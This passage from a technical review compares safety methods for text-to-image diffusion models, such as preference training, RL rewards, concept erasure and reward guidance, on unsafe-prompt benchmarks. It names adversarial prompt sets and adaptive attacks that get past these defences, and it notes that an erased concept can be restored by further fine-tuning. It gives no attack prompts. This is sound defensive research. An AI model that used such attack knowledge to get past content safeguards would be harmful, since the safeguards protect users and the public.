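The CLIP scores are also odd, staying at about 27.3 for all three subsets and then jumping by five points with the full dataset. The claim that more data helps therefore depends entirely on the last row. More data would probably raise the scores gradually, so some other difference in training or evaluation may be involved. Repeating each run with several random subsets would show whether the last row reflects the amount of data.

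Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) also found no steady benefit from a larger training set in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, a reinforcement-learning study. They trained with about 1,900 nudity prompts and varied the number of harmless ones. The average unsafe score on nudity prompts was 0.700 with 2,000 harmless prompts, 0.246 with 7,000 and 0.816 with 100,000. Nudity prompts made up less than 2% of the largest set, so the generator was probably trained on them too rarely. The balance between harmful and harmless examples may matter more than the size of the dataset.

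### Reinforcement learning for safety

Preference pairs are fixed before training begins, so they don't include images the generator produces after its weights change. SafeDiffusion-R1 instead generates new images throughout training and compares them using GRPO. It requires only prompts, not labelled images.

A reward for matching the prompt would normally encourage nudity when the prompt asks for it. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by changing the text with which the image is compared. They use HPSv2, a CLIP-style model of human preferences, to encode a set of safe descriptions and a set of unsafe ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a safety direction v. If the prompt's vector z_c points away from v, the reward becomes

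r = z_x · (z_c + k · v) / ‖z_c + k · v‖

where z_x is the image's vector and k, the steering strength, is 0.5. For other prompts, the reward is the usual z_x · z_c.

In two dimensions, let v = (0, 1) and let an unsafe prompt have the vector (0.98, −0.2). An image that matches the prompt exactly has the same vector, and a safe version of the scene has the vector (0.98, 0.2). The ordinary reward is 1.00 for the unsafe image and 0.92 for the safe one. With steering, the rewards are 0.88 and 1.00, so the safe image scores higher, and the reward still depends on the subject of the prompt.

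Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the nudity prompts and about 7,100 harmless prompts involving counts, colours and positions. On I2P, the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected fell from 646 to 31, and the share of images that the Q16 classifier flagged as inappropriate fell from 48.9% to 18.1%. In the violence category, the share fell from 46.3% to 17.3%, even though the unsafe training prompts were about nudity. The shares for harassment and illegal activity fell less, to 25.1% and 26.0%.

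A version that used only unsafe descriptions reduced the NudeNet count further, to 15, but left 33.4% of images inappropriate overall. A simpler reward, the negative of the CLIP score on unsafe prompts with no harmless prompts, cut the unsafe score from 0.99 to 0.018 but raised FID from 90.91 to 167.49. The steering reward reached an unsafe score of 0.002 with an FID of 98.52. As with AlignGuard's black images, training worked better when the generator learned what to produce instead of unsafe content as well as what to avoid.

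The effect on ordinary images was mixed. The GenEval score rose from 42.1% to 47.8%, but the harmless training prompts resembled those in the GenEval test. When the training used only nudity prompts, the score rose to 44.1%. FID on everyday captions worsened from 37.35 to 52.28, which Kumar and colleagues attribute mainly to training on generated images. Their safety tests used I2P and about 2,200 other nudity prompts, so those tests do not show how the method handles adversarial prompt sets.

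Reinforcement learning can also improve safety without retraining the generator. Han and Lee train a small network to decide when to correct the frozen generator's noise prediction. Their reward also penalizes moving the latent far from where the unmodified sampler would have taken it, which has a similar purpose to DPOK's KL penalty.

### A boundary that varies by user

AlignGuard and SafeDiffusion-R1 apply the same safety boundary to every user. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) argues that people need different ones. For example, a medical teacher may need anatomical images that a parent would want to block.

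The preference data was based on 1,000 simulated users with different ages, genders, religions and health conditions. GPT-4.1-mini inferred which kinds of content each user would want to ban or allow. These preferences could vary across seven categories, including violence, sexuality and self-harm. The personalised training excluded illegal content, intellectual property infringement and political content because they call for the same restrictions for everyone.

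The resulting dataset, Sage, has 44,100 preference pairs. Each pair contains a harmful image and a safe version, and the user's profile can reverse the preference:

| Prompt | User's setting for the content | Preferred image |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Either | Safe |
| Unsafe | Banned | Safe |
| Unsafe | Allowed | Harmful |

The generator receives the profile as a vector u. The denoiser's cross-attention layers normally connect parts of the image to words in the prompt. An adapter in each of these layers adds a second attention operation that connects the image to u, and the layer outputs the sum of the two. Training changes only the adapter, using the Diffusion-DPO loss with u as an additional input to both the current and the reference denoiser.

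One generator can therefore serve many users, with each profile taking 16 KB of storage. The adapter increases the parameter count by 2.5% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 12% for SDXL, and generation takes about 6% longer on both. Lei and colleagues report that restrictive profiles suppressed more harmful content, while permissive ones allowed better image quality.

They also checked the simulated preferences with human annotators and found high agreement (κ = 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This suggests that the labels are plausible for the profiles, but not that real people with those characteristics share the preferences. Two people of the same age and religion can want different limits, so a service would do better to ask users for their limits than to infer them from personal details. It would also have to control who can choose a permissive profile,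 because the same weights can produce the harmful image when u allows it.

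## How guidance and retraining are mathematically related

Under ideal conditions, reward guidance and fine-tuning produce the same distribution of images. A guided sampler can therefore supply training targets for fine-tuning, and a fine-tuned generator can guide the original one.

### The shared target

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty looks for the distribution p that maximises

E_p[R(x)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

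As before, p_ref is the original generator's distribution. The derivation of DPO used the solution without proving it:

p*(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(R(x)/β) / Z

Z is the average of exp(R/β) over the original generator's images. Solving for R, as in that derivation, and substituting the result into the objective cancels the p_ref terms:

E_p[R(x)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term on the right does not depend on p. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so the maximum is at p = p*.

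For suppression, let R = log r and β = 1/ω. Then exp(R/β) = r^ω, so the best distribution is proportional to p_ref · r^ω, which is also the target of ideal guidance with weight ω. In the earlier example, ideal fine-tuning would leave 0.7% crossed sevens with β = 1 and 0.04% with β = 0.5, the same shares as weighting by r and r².

Using r itself as the reward, instead of log r, suppresses crossed sevens much less. With β = 1, their odds fall by a factor of only exp(0.95 − 0.05) ≈ 2.5 instead of 19, which leaves 5.2%. Even an image with r = 0 keeps some probability, whereas log r would remove it completely. An operator who uses a classifier's probability directly as the reward therefore needs a much smaller β.

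### The value function

The target describes finished images, but guidance and fine-tuning both act on noisy ones. The soft value function, which predicts the final reward from a noisy image, connects the two. Its general form is

V_t(x_t) = β · log E[exp(R(x_0)/β) | x_t]

With R = log r and β = 1, this is the log r_t(x_t) of classifier guidance.

Uehara and colleagues show that the ideal sampler reweights each denoising step by the change in value:

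p*(x_{t−1} | x_t) = p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t) · exp[(V_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) − V_t(x_t)) / β]

Over a whole run, the intermediate values cancel. Only the finished image's reward remains, apart from the value of the starting noise, which is nearly constant. The ideal sampler therefore draws from p*. Its score is

∇ log p*_t(x_t) = ∇ log p_ref,t(x_t) + (1/β) · ∇V_t(x_t)

Guidance estimates the last term for the current image, uses it for one step and discards it. Fine-tuning trains the denoiser to produce the whole sum, so the correction becomes part of the weights. In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee and colleagues prove that many fine-tuning methods, including DRaFT, ReFL, DPOK and Flow-GRPO, minimise some version of

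‖s_θ − (s_ref + Ψ)‖²

where s_θ and s_ref are the current and original scores and Ψ is the method's estimate of (1/β) · ∇V_t. The methods differ mainly in how they calculate Ψ and how much weight they give to each step. Diffusion-DPO does not fit this formula because it learns from a fixed set of pairs, although its derivation starts from the same target.

A network can also learn the value function directly. Uehara and colleagues describe generating images with the original model, saving the intermediate noisy images, and training a network to predict exp(R(x_0)/β) from those noisy images. With R = log r and β = 1, that quantity is r(x_0), so the network serves the same purpose as a classifier trained on noisy images. Another method, soft Q-learning, trains the network to predict the value at the next, less noisy step instead of the final reward.

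### Where the equivalence fails

Neither approach has the exact value function. In the one-number example, the gradient from the clean estimate at x_t = −1.5 was 5.73, while the exact gradient was 2.50. Guidance would apply that error to one image, but a generator trained on the same gradient would learn it permanently. Some fine-tuning methods add a small network to correct the error, but Lee and colleagues found that these networks contributed almost nothing.

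Even with exact values, fine-tuning may not reach its target. Guidance corrects one image at a time, while fine-tuning has to find a single set of weights that works for every prompt and noise level. Uehara and colleagues consider fine-tuning much harder for this reason, and warn that reinforcement learning often converges to a suboptimal solution.

Guidance and fine-tuning also differ on prompts outside the training data. The fine-tuning objective averages over the training prompts, so it doesn't ensure the right correction for a very different prompt. Guidance recalculates its correction from the image being generated, so it can respond to an unfamiliar prompt if the reward model detects the unwanted content. This could be an advantage against adversarial prompts.

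Preference labels may also imply a different reward from log r. If R = log r, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that people prefer the first image as

P = r(x⁺) / (r(x⁺) + r(x⁻))

For images with r = 0.95 and r = 0.05, the more acceptable image should win 95% of comparisons. AlignGuard's labels instead make the safe image win every time, which corresponds to an infinite difference in reward. Training can then always lower the DPO loss by widening the reward gap between the two images, so the result depends on when training stops as well as on β.

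The shared target also depends on the KL penalty. As the penalty's weight β approaches zero, p* concentrates on the images with the highest reward. Basic DDPO has no penalty, so how far the fine-tuned model moves from the original generator depends on the learning rate and the length of training. GRPO does not lead to the exponential formula even with a penalty, as Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025) note in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*.

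### Training the generator to imitate a guided sampler

An operator can compute guidance during training instead of for every image. Uehara and colleagues call this policy distillation. A guided sampler acts as the teacher, and the generator is fine-tuned to match its denoising steps.

The result depends on how training measures the mismatch between the generator and the teacher. Minimising KL(teacher ‖ generator) penalises the generator for missing any kind of image the teacher makes, which helps preserve variety. It amounts to ordinary training with more weight on high-value steps, much like the reward-weighted training in the previous section. Minimising KL(generator ‖ teacher) mainly penalises images the teacher would rarely make, so the generator can end up producing only a few kinds of image that the teacher often makes. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has this second objective.

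Erased Stable Diffusion, the method of Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, uses a negative prompt as the teacher. For an unwanted concept u, a frozen copy of the original denoiser calculates

ε_target = ε_ref(x_t, t) − μ · [ε_ref(x_t, t, u) − ε_ref(x_t, t)]

Training then reduces the squared difference between this target and the new denoiser's prediction for the prompt u. It needs only the concept's name, not images or labels.

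The bracket contains the gradient of the implicit classifier, so the method fits the shared target. For the prompt u, the reward is −log p(u | x) and β is 1/μ. When a prompt names the concept, the trained generator moves away from it. Gandikota and colleagues report that the method suppressed explicit images about as well as Safe Latent Diffusion or training on censored data.

They also argue that the removal is permanent, because a user with access to the weights cannot switch it off. But that user can fine-tune the model again, and *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) points out that research on concept erasure has paid little attention to whether the concept stays suppressed afterward.

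According to *All but One* (2023), Erased Stable Diffusion tends to replace the erased concept with something completely unrelated and disturbs other concepts. Classifier-free guidance may contribute, because at a typical setting of w = 6.5 it multiplies the trained push away from the concept by 7.5.

Safe self-distillation, from *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), has a gentler target. It trains the prediction for the unwanted concept to match the prediction for an empty prompt, which is the formula above with μ = 0. Naming the concept then has no effect, so classifier-free guidance has no difference to amplify. However, the concept can still appear as often as it does in images made without a prompt. *All but One* found that both methods erased concepts impressively but also distorted the content and layout of images.

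### Distilling a search

The teacher can also be a search. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces DAV, a method that alternates between searching and training. During the search, the sampler proposes several candidates for the next noisy image, using the reward's gradient if there is one. It estimates each candidate's value from its clean estimate and is more likely to continue from candidates with high values. It gives early estimates less weight because they are less reliable. Training then makes the denoising steps found by the search more likely, and the next search starts from the updated generator.

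DAV was better than two other fine-tuning methods at making Stable Diffusion 1.5 produce attractive images. The aesthetic score was the training reward, and ImageReward was a separate check. The diversity score measures how much the images differ from one another.

| Method | Aesthetic score | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
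| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV with a KL penalty | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAS (search only, no training) | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |

DAV lost less variety than DDPO or DRaFT, as expected from the choice of divergence, but DAS lost none. Searching again with the trained DAV generator raised the aesthetic score to 9.18, so training alone had not achieved all the improvement possible with search.

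Repeating the two stages also changes the target. With perfect searching and training, each round multiplies the current distribution by exp(R/β) and renormalizes it, so after k rounds the generator's distribution is p_ref · exp(k · R/β) / Z. This is the same as dividing the original penalty weight β by k. For the crossed sevens, with R = log r and β = 1, each round would divide their odds by 19 again. DAV's optional KL penalty counters this drift by penalizing each new generator for diverging from the original one.

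### Using a fine-tuned generator as guidance

The value-function formula can also be used to recover the guidance term from a fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning has reached its target, the new score minus the original score equals (1/β) · ∇V_t. The difference between the two denoisers' predictions can therefore be used as a reward gradient, and computing it requires no reward model or backward pass.

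Jin and colleagues use this difference in Reinforcement Learning Guidance. At each step, the sampler runs both denoisers and combines their predictions:

ε̂ = ε_ref + γ · (ε_θ − ε_ref)

With γ = 0 this is the original generator, and with γ = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the effect of fine-tuning, and values above 1 strengthen it. (The papers in this section write γ as w or λ.)

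The corresponding distribution is p_ref^(1−γ) · p_θ^γ. Substituting the ideal fine-tuned distribution for p_θ gives

p_ref(x) · exp(γ · R(x)/β) / Z

so changing γ has the same effect as retraining with a penalty of β/γ. If fine-tuning with β = 1 had reduced crossed sevens to 0.7%, γ = 0.5 would allow 3.0% and γ = 2 would reduce them to 0.04%.

Jin and colleagues tested this on a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fine-tuned with GRPO to write legible text in images. Text accuracy was 54.3% for the original generator, 88.6% after fine-tuning and 93.0% with γ = 2.8. The aesthetic score fell from 5.40 to 5.20 to 5.00 across the same three settings. The accuracy gain suggests the method is useful even for GRPO, where the exact formula doesn't apply.

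The argument has an acknowledged gap, which it shares with classifier-free guidance, because the mixtures at different noise levels do not fit together exactly. It also assumes that the fine-tuned generator has reached its target.

Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, mix the denoising steps instead of the scores. In a sampler that adds fresh noise, both generators draw the next noisy image from a Gaussian. Raising the two Gaussians to the powers 1 − γ and γ and multiplying them gives another Gaussian. If their variances are equal, as they usually are, the variance stays the same and the mean is

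μ_new = (1 − γ) · μ_ref + γ · μ_θ

*DeRaDiff* makes the same correction as Reinforcement Learning Guidance, but has the advantage of the test that came with it. Manujith and colleagues trained SDXL six times, each with a different penalty strength between 500 and 10,000 (on Diffusion-DPO's scale), then used one of the trained generators to imitate the others. Each training run took about 336 GPU-hours.

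Starting from a penalty of 2,000, they imitated the stronger penalties with a PickScore error of at most 0.14%. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the actual scores at those penalties differed by only about 0.2%. The average error over all 15 pairs in which γ was at most 1 is a better measure. It was 0.00036, about a quarter of the standard deviation of the scores. Imitating a weaker penalty was less accurate, with an error of 1.35% when going from 2,000 to 500 (γ = 4).

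### Moving the correction to a larger generator

The difference between the predictions can also steer a third generator. Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, fine-tune a small flow-matching model and add the change in its predicted velocity to that of a larger model:

v̂_large = v_large + γ · (v_small,tuned − v_small)

Subtracting one small model's velocity from the other's removes what the two models have in common, including their lower image quality, and keeps the effect of fine-tuning. All three models must use the same latent space and add noise in the same way. If they do, the formula gives the exact velocity for the product of the large model's distribution at that noise level and the ratio of the two small models' distributions.

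The remaining approximation is in the value function, which averages over the images a particular generator could produce from x_t. The small and large models could turn the same noisy image into different final images. The correction is reliable only for noisy images that are plausible under both models.

Xie and colleagues used versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2.5 billion parameters) to steer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (8 billion). Fine-tuning raised the small model's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.93. Steering raised the large model's score from 0.68 to 0.90 without changing its weights. The large model improved most at placing objects correctly, where its score rose from 0.28 to 0.91.

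In principle, an operator could train a small model to avoid unwanted content and use it to steer a whole family of larger models away from that content. Neither this method nor the two before it has been tested on that task. The approach would probably work less well for content that a large model can generate but the small one cannot, because the small model would have learned little about avoiding it.

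### Generating new weights for each image

*HyperAlign* (Xie, Guo and Gong, 2026) combines features of guidance and fine-tuning. It trains a hypernetwork, a second network that takes the prompt, the noisy image and the step number and outputs a LoRA for the frozen generator. The correction can therefore vary from image to image, as in guidance, but the sampler doesn't have to calculate a reward gradient.

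Training backpropagates the reward of the estimated clean image through the generator into the hypernetwork's weights. A second loss term trains the adjusted generator to denoise images that people preferred, to limit the loss of image quality as the reward rises. One version of the hypernetwork generates a new LoRA at every sampling step, and a faster version generates one at the start and reuses it.

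This table compares the two versions with other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. DyMO is a reward-guidance method. All the methods used HPSv2 for training or guidance, so ImageReward is the more independent measure.

| Method | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.2500 | 0.111 | 3 |
| DyMO | 0.2944 | 0.694 | 162 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.2925 | 0.689 | 3 |
| *HyperAlign*, one LoRA per image | 0.2877 | 0.595 | 3 |
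| *HyperAlign*, one LoRA per step | 0.2957 | 0.773 | 5 |

Updating the LoRA at every step gave the best scores and took two seconds longer than the original generator. Training the hypernetwork took eight GPU-hours, about as long as generating 178 images with DyMO. As with fine-tuning, the hypernetwork has to be retrained if the operator's policy changes.

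## Measured comparisons of suppression and image quality

Reward guidance and fine-tuning have the same target distribution of images in theory, but both miss it in practice, and only experiments can show by how much. Five studies have tested guidance methods and fine-tuned generators on the same unsafe prompts, all using Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, and the studies rank the methods in conflicting orders. None compares reward guidance directly with preference training.

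### Preference training against text-based guidance

Liu and colleagues compared AlignGuard, their preference-trained generator, with three other defences on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Safe Latent Diffusion guides sampling with text, and Erased Stable Diffusion fine-tunes the generator. UCE also changes the weights, but it calculates the change with a formula instead of training. Two classifiers, Q16 and NudeNet, judged the images. The first three columns of numbers give the inappropriate probability. (Unsafe Diffusion is here a set of 932 prompts, not the classifier of the same name.)

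| Method | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | AlignGuard's test prompts | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 33.52 | 69.77 |
| AlignGuard | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 32.32 | 70.96 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 32.24 | 71.45 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 29.61 | 72.98 |
| UCE | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 32.01 | 72.01 |

AlignGuard had the lowest rate of flagged images on all three prompt sets. I2P and Unsafe Diffusion are the better tests because people wrote their prompts, while a language model wrote AlignGuard's own training and test prompts. The rate on AlignGuard's test prompts can hardly fall further, because the classifiers also flagged 6% of images made from everyday captions.

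AlignGuard trained on image pairs covering 723 harmful concepts, whereas the other methods received only the names of seven categories, such as "violence". Liu and colleagues used the short list because, they report, all the other methods collapsed when given the full list of concepts. In their supplementary results with the full list, the CLIP score fell to 19.01 for Erased Stable Diffusion and 3.06 for UCE. Safe Latent Diffusion, however, performed well with the full list, with an inappropriate probability of 0.20 on I2P and a CLIP score of 32.49. The short list therefore did not put it at a disadvantage, but testing it at medium strength may have, because its stronger settings suppress more.

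Liu and colleagues also used four attack methods to make their test prompts adversarial. AlignGuard's inappropriate probability ranged from 0.07 to 0.12, compared with 0.21 to 0.43 for Erased Stable Diffusion and 0.43 to 0.67 without a defence. This test included no guidance method.

AlignGuard preserved variety on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The average perceptual difference between pairs of images (LPIPS) was 0.71 before and after fine-tuning. On SDXL, this difference fell slightly from 0.62 to 0.59, and FID rose from 68.90 to 75.20. The inappropriate probability on I2P fell from 0.31 to 0.08, but Liu and colleagues tested no other defence on SDXL.

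### Classifier guidance against fine-tuned generators

Kil and colleagues came closer to testing reward guidance, because their method, ASCG, steers with the gradient of a trained classifier. They compared it with two fine-tuning methods, Erased Stable Diffusion and safe self-distillation. The percentages are the shares of images that the vision-language model Qwen3-VL judged safe or only partially nude.

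| Method | UnlearnDiff | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55.6% | 21.5% | 22.8% | – | 26.7 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 85.9% | 78.5% | 71.1% | 4.91 | 26.0 |
| Safe self-distillation | 90.8% | 88.6% | 81.3% | 4.73 | 26.1 |
| ASCG | 88.7% | 83.5% | 59.0% | 9.96 | 26.2 |
| SAFREE | 90.1% | 77.2% | 75.5% | 8.96 | 26.4 |
| SAFREE with ASCG | 91.5% | 87.3% | 79.9% | 12.28 | 26.4 |

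Safe self-distillation did better than ASCG on all three sets, by 22 percentage points on MMA-Diffusion. It also had a lower FID, but a slightly lower CLIP score. It learned from the concept's name alone, while the ASCG classifier needed 6,000 labelled images.

In Kil and colleagues' table, SAFREE with ASCG has the highest success rate on every prompt set among methods that do not fine-tune the generator. They claim the highest rate without that qualification, though they print the fine-tuned methods in grey, and one of these, safe self-distillation, scored higher on Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion.

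Safe self-distillation and the combined method performed about equally well, and both clearly outperformed classifier guidance alone. Judging by the percentages, UnlearnDiff has 142 prompts and Ring-A-Bell has 79, so each of the top two methods did better on one of these sets by a single image. On MMA-Diffusion, the gap between them is 14 images in 1,000, which could easily be chance.

### Studies in which guidance wins

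*Decoupled Safety Control* reports the opposite ranking on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its controller, added to SAFREE, had an attack success rate of 2.5% on Ring-A-Bell, compared with 45.6% for Erased Stable Diffusion and 17.7% for RECE, which extends UCE by repeatedly finding and removing text embeddings that still produce the concept. On MMA-Diffusion, the rates were 16.7%, 62.8% and 65.1% respectively. The comparison includes no preference-trained generator, and the controller uses differences between noise predictions instead of a trained reward model.

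Choi and colleagues compared fine-tuned generators with their own Concept Removal Guidance, which needs no classifier, and with Safe Text embedding Guidance, which uses one. MACE, one of the fine-tuned methods, uses a formula to change the cross-attention layers and combines this with LoRA training. The percentages are attack success rates, and the Ring-A-Bell column shows the range over three versions of that set.

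| Method | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.5–92.6% | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% | 31.10 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 2.1–5.3% | 15.2% | 29.6% | 24.2% | 31.39 |
| MACE | 13.7–17.9% | 15.9% | 15.5% | 12.7% | 29.15 |
| Safe Text embedding Guidance | 27.4–32.6% | 33.1% | 31.7% | 58.4% | 29.53 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 1.1–2.1% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 30.85 |

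Concept Removal Guidance had the lowest rate on every set except MMA-Diffusion, where MACE's was lower. Safe Text embedding Guidance, which uses a classifier, did worse than Erased Stable Diffusion on every set and also had a lower CLIP score. Its developers, Na and colleagues, report instead that it consistently outperformed fine-tuned generators. The method has several settings for strength and timing, and rival researchers' choice of these could explain part of the difference.

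Guidance with a trained image model does better in tests by Sakurai and colleagues, whose T2S2 method uses CLIP. The fine-tuned generators include AdvUnlearn, which uses adversarial training to resist attacks. The percentages are NudeNet detection rates.

| Method | I2P | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiff | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9.7% | 72.8% | 62.0% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 25.93 |
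| Erased Stable Diffusion | 3.0% | 34.7% | 16.5% | 10.2% | 16.2% | 25.17 |
| MACE | 4.3% | 6.8% | 8.9% | 7.0% | 8.5% | 23.89 |
| AdvUnlearn | 9.6% | 1.3% | 5.0% | 3.8% | 4.2% | 23.59 |
| T2S2, stronger setting | 3.2% | 5.4% | 10.1% | 6.9% | 4.9% | 25.25 |

AdvUnlearn suppressed the most nudity on the four adversarial sets, but its images matched everyday captions less well. T2S2 suppressed about as much as MACE and kept a CLIP score 1.4 points higher, the best result for image-based guidance in the five studies. AdvUnlearn's rate on I2P is puzzling because it is practically the same as with no defence, although ordinary prompts should be easier to handle than attacks.

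These adversarial sets are all fixed lists that predate the newest defences. A low rate on them shows that old attacks no longer work, but an attacker could search for new prompts that get past the defended system. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be vulnerable to such adaptive attacks.

### Why the rankings conflict

Four of the studies tested both Erased Stable Diffusion and SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with NudeNet as a judge. Their results differ on which method is better. Each cell gives the share of images NudeNet flagged, first with Erased Stable Diffusion and then with SAFREE. For Choi and colleagues, the Ring-A-Bell column uses the last of their three versions.

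| Study | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | MMA-Diffusion, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kil and colleagues | 35.4% / 8.9% | 45.1% / 14.1% | 64.6% / 34.8% | 94.5% |
| *Decoupled Safety Control* | 45.6% / 27.8% | 42.2% / 35.3% | 62.8% / 60.1% | 96.2% |
| Choi and colleagues | 4.2% / 36.8% | 29.6% / 27.5% | 24.2% / 61.1% | 94.9% |
| Sakurai and colleagues | 16.5% / 25.3% | 16.2% / 22.5% | 10.2% / 28.4% | 48.4% |

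SAFREE is better on every set in the first two studies, while Erased Stable Diffusion is better on most sets in the other two. The studies in the second and third rows used the same type of sampler with 50 steps and counted an image as unsafe if its NudeNet score exceeded 0.6. On MMA-Diffusion, they report similar rates for the undefended generator and for SAFREE, but their rates for Erased Stable Diffusion are 62.8% and 24.2%. The results most likely differ because the studies tested different fine-tuned weights under the same name.

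Liu and colleagues found a similar effect. A published version of Erased Stable Diffusion, trained to remove nudity, had an inappropriate probability of 0.48 on their broader test prompts. When they trained the method on their seven categories, the probability was 0.22. Readers therefore can't infer much about how well a particular generator will perform from the name of its fine-tuning method.

The UnlearnDiff prompt set also varies between studies. It has 116 prompts in *Decoupled Safety Control*, but the percentages reported by Kil and colleagues imply 142. Among images generated from MMA-Diffusion prompts without a defense, Sakurai and colleagues found about half as many with nudity as the other studies did, so they probably used a narrower definition of nudity or different sampling settings.

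The choice of judge can change the ranking even when the images are the same. Kil and colleagues judged their images with both Qwen3-VL and NudeNet, so the MMA-Diffusion results can be scored under three rules. Each column gives the share of images that pass.

| Method | Safe or partially nude (Qwen3-VL) | Safe only (Qwen3-VL) | Not flagged (NudeNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22.8% | 8.2% | 5.5% |
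| Safe self-distillation | 81.3% | 54.4% | 43.9% |
| ASCG | 59.0% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| SAFREE | 75.5% | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| SAFREE with ASCG | 79.9% | 58.1% | 75.1% |

Safe self-distillation is slightly ahead if partial nudity is acceptable, but SAFREE with ASCG leads if it is not. That lead grows to 31 percentage points when NudeNet is used to detect nudity. ASCG alone is the weakest defence in all three cases, trailing the leader by 22 percentage points when partial nudity is acceptable, 42 when it is not, and 63 with NudeNet.

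Which of the two judges flags more images depends on the defence. With safe self-distillation, NudeNet flagged 56.1% of the images, while Qwen3-VL classified 43.3% as showing partial or full nudity. With SAFREE and ASCG together, NudeNet flagged 24.9% and Qwen3-VL 38.6%. No single correction factor would make the NudeNet figures comparable across defences, because NudeNet's errors depend on how each defence changes the images.

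NudeNet also passes images that have nothing to do with the prompt, so a low flag rate can make suppression look better than it is. With RECE, it flagged only 11.4% of the Ring-A-Bell images, but Qwen3-VL judged 45.6% of the same images irrelevant to their prompts, compared with 3.8% for safe self-distillation. In an extreme case from Liu and colleagues' tests, the collapsed version of UCE had an inappropriate probability of 0.02 on their own test prompts because it had largely lost the ability to make images that fit a prompt.

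Human labels would help settle these disagreements, but the available ones cover only guidance methods. For *Decoupled Safety Control*, five PhD students labelled 1,000 MMA-Diffusion images per method without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives the share of images rated unsafe by each of three judges, including ShieldGemma 2, a model trained to classify unsafe images.

| Judge | Safe Latent Diffusion + Safety-Guided Flow | Safe Latent Diffusion + Decoupled Safety Control | SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | SAFREE + Decoupled Safety Control |
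|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 29.7% | 16.9% | 42.3% | 16.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 43.1% | 12.8% | 51.4% | 7.2% |
| People | 44.1% | 15.3% | 47.9% | 13.1% |

Decoupled Safety Control scored better than Safety-Guided Flow with all three judges, so large differences between methods can hold across judges. Smaller differences may depend on the judge. The two versions of Safety-Guided Flow differed by almost 13 percentage points when scored by NudeNet, but by less than 4 when scored by people. Many of the gaps between guidance and fine-tuning are no larger than that NudeNet gap.

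### Effects on ordinary images

The image-quality results are even harder to compare because the studies calculate FID in different ways. The table shows this for Erased Stable Diffusion. The last column gives the change in CLIP score relative to the undefended generator in the same study.

| Study | Reference images | Number of captions | FID, no defence | FID, Erased Stable Diffusion | Change in CLIP score |
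|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | COCO photographs | 3,000 | 69.77 | 72.98 | −3.9 |
| *Decoupled Safety Control* | COCO images | 10,000 | 25.04 | 27.38 | −0.8 |
| Choi and colleagues | The undefended generator's images | 1,000 | – | 53.39 | +0.3 |
| Kil and colleagues | The undefended generator's images | not reported | – | 4.91 | −0.7 |
| Sakurai and colleagues | unclear | 30,000 | not reported | 44.21 | −0.8 |

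The number of images alone makes a large difference to FID, which tends to be higher for small samples. For SAFREE with Decoupled Safety Control, FID was 20.95 on 10,000 captions and 17.14 on the full set of 30,000. Sample size probably explains part of the gap between the FIDs of 53.39 and 4.91.

FID measures how realistic the images are as a group if the reference images are photographs, but how much the defence changed the images if the reference images come from the undefended generator. The second kind of reference penalises equally good but different pictures, which favours methods that leave sampling unchanged when they detect nothing unsafe. Sakurai and colleagues write that they used real photographs, but SPM, a fine-tuned generator in their table, has an FID of 2.78, which would be implausibly close to real photographs. SPM also left nudity on P4D almost unchanged, so its images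 were probably very similar to the original generator's, which may have been the actual reference.

T2S2 has an FID of 12.92, compared with 44.56 for AdvUnlearn. This is therefore better evidence that T2S2 preserves the outputs for harmless prompts than that its images look better. Kil and colleagues found the reverse pattern, in which classifier guidance changed everyday images more than safe self-distillation did.

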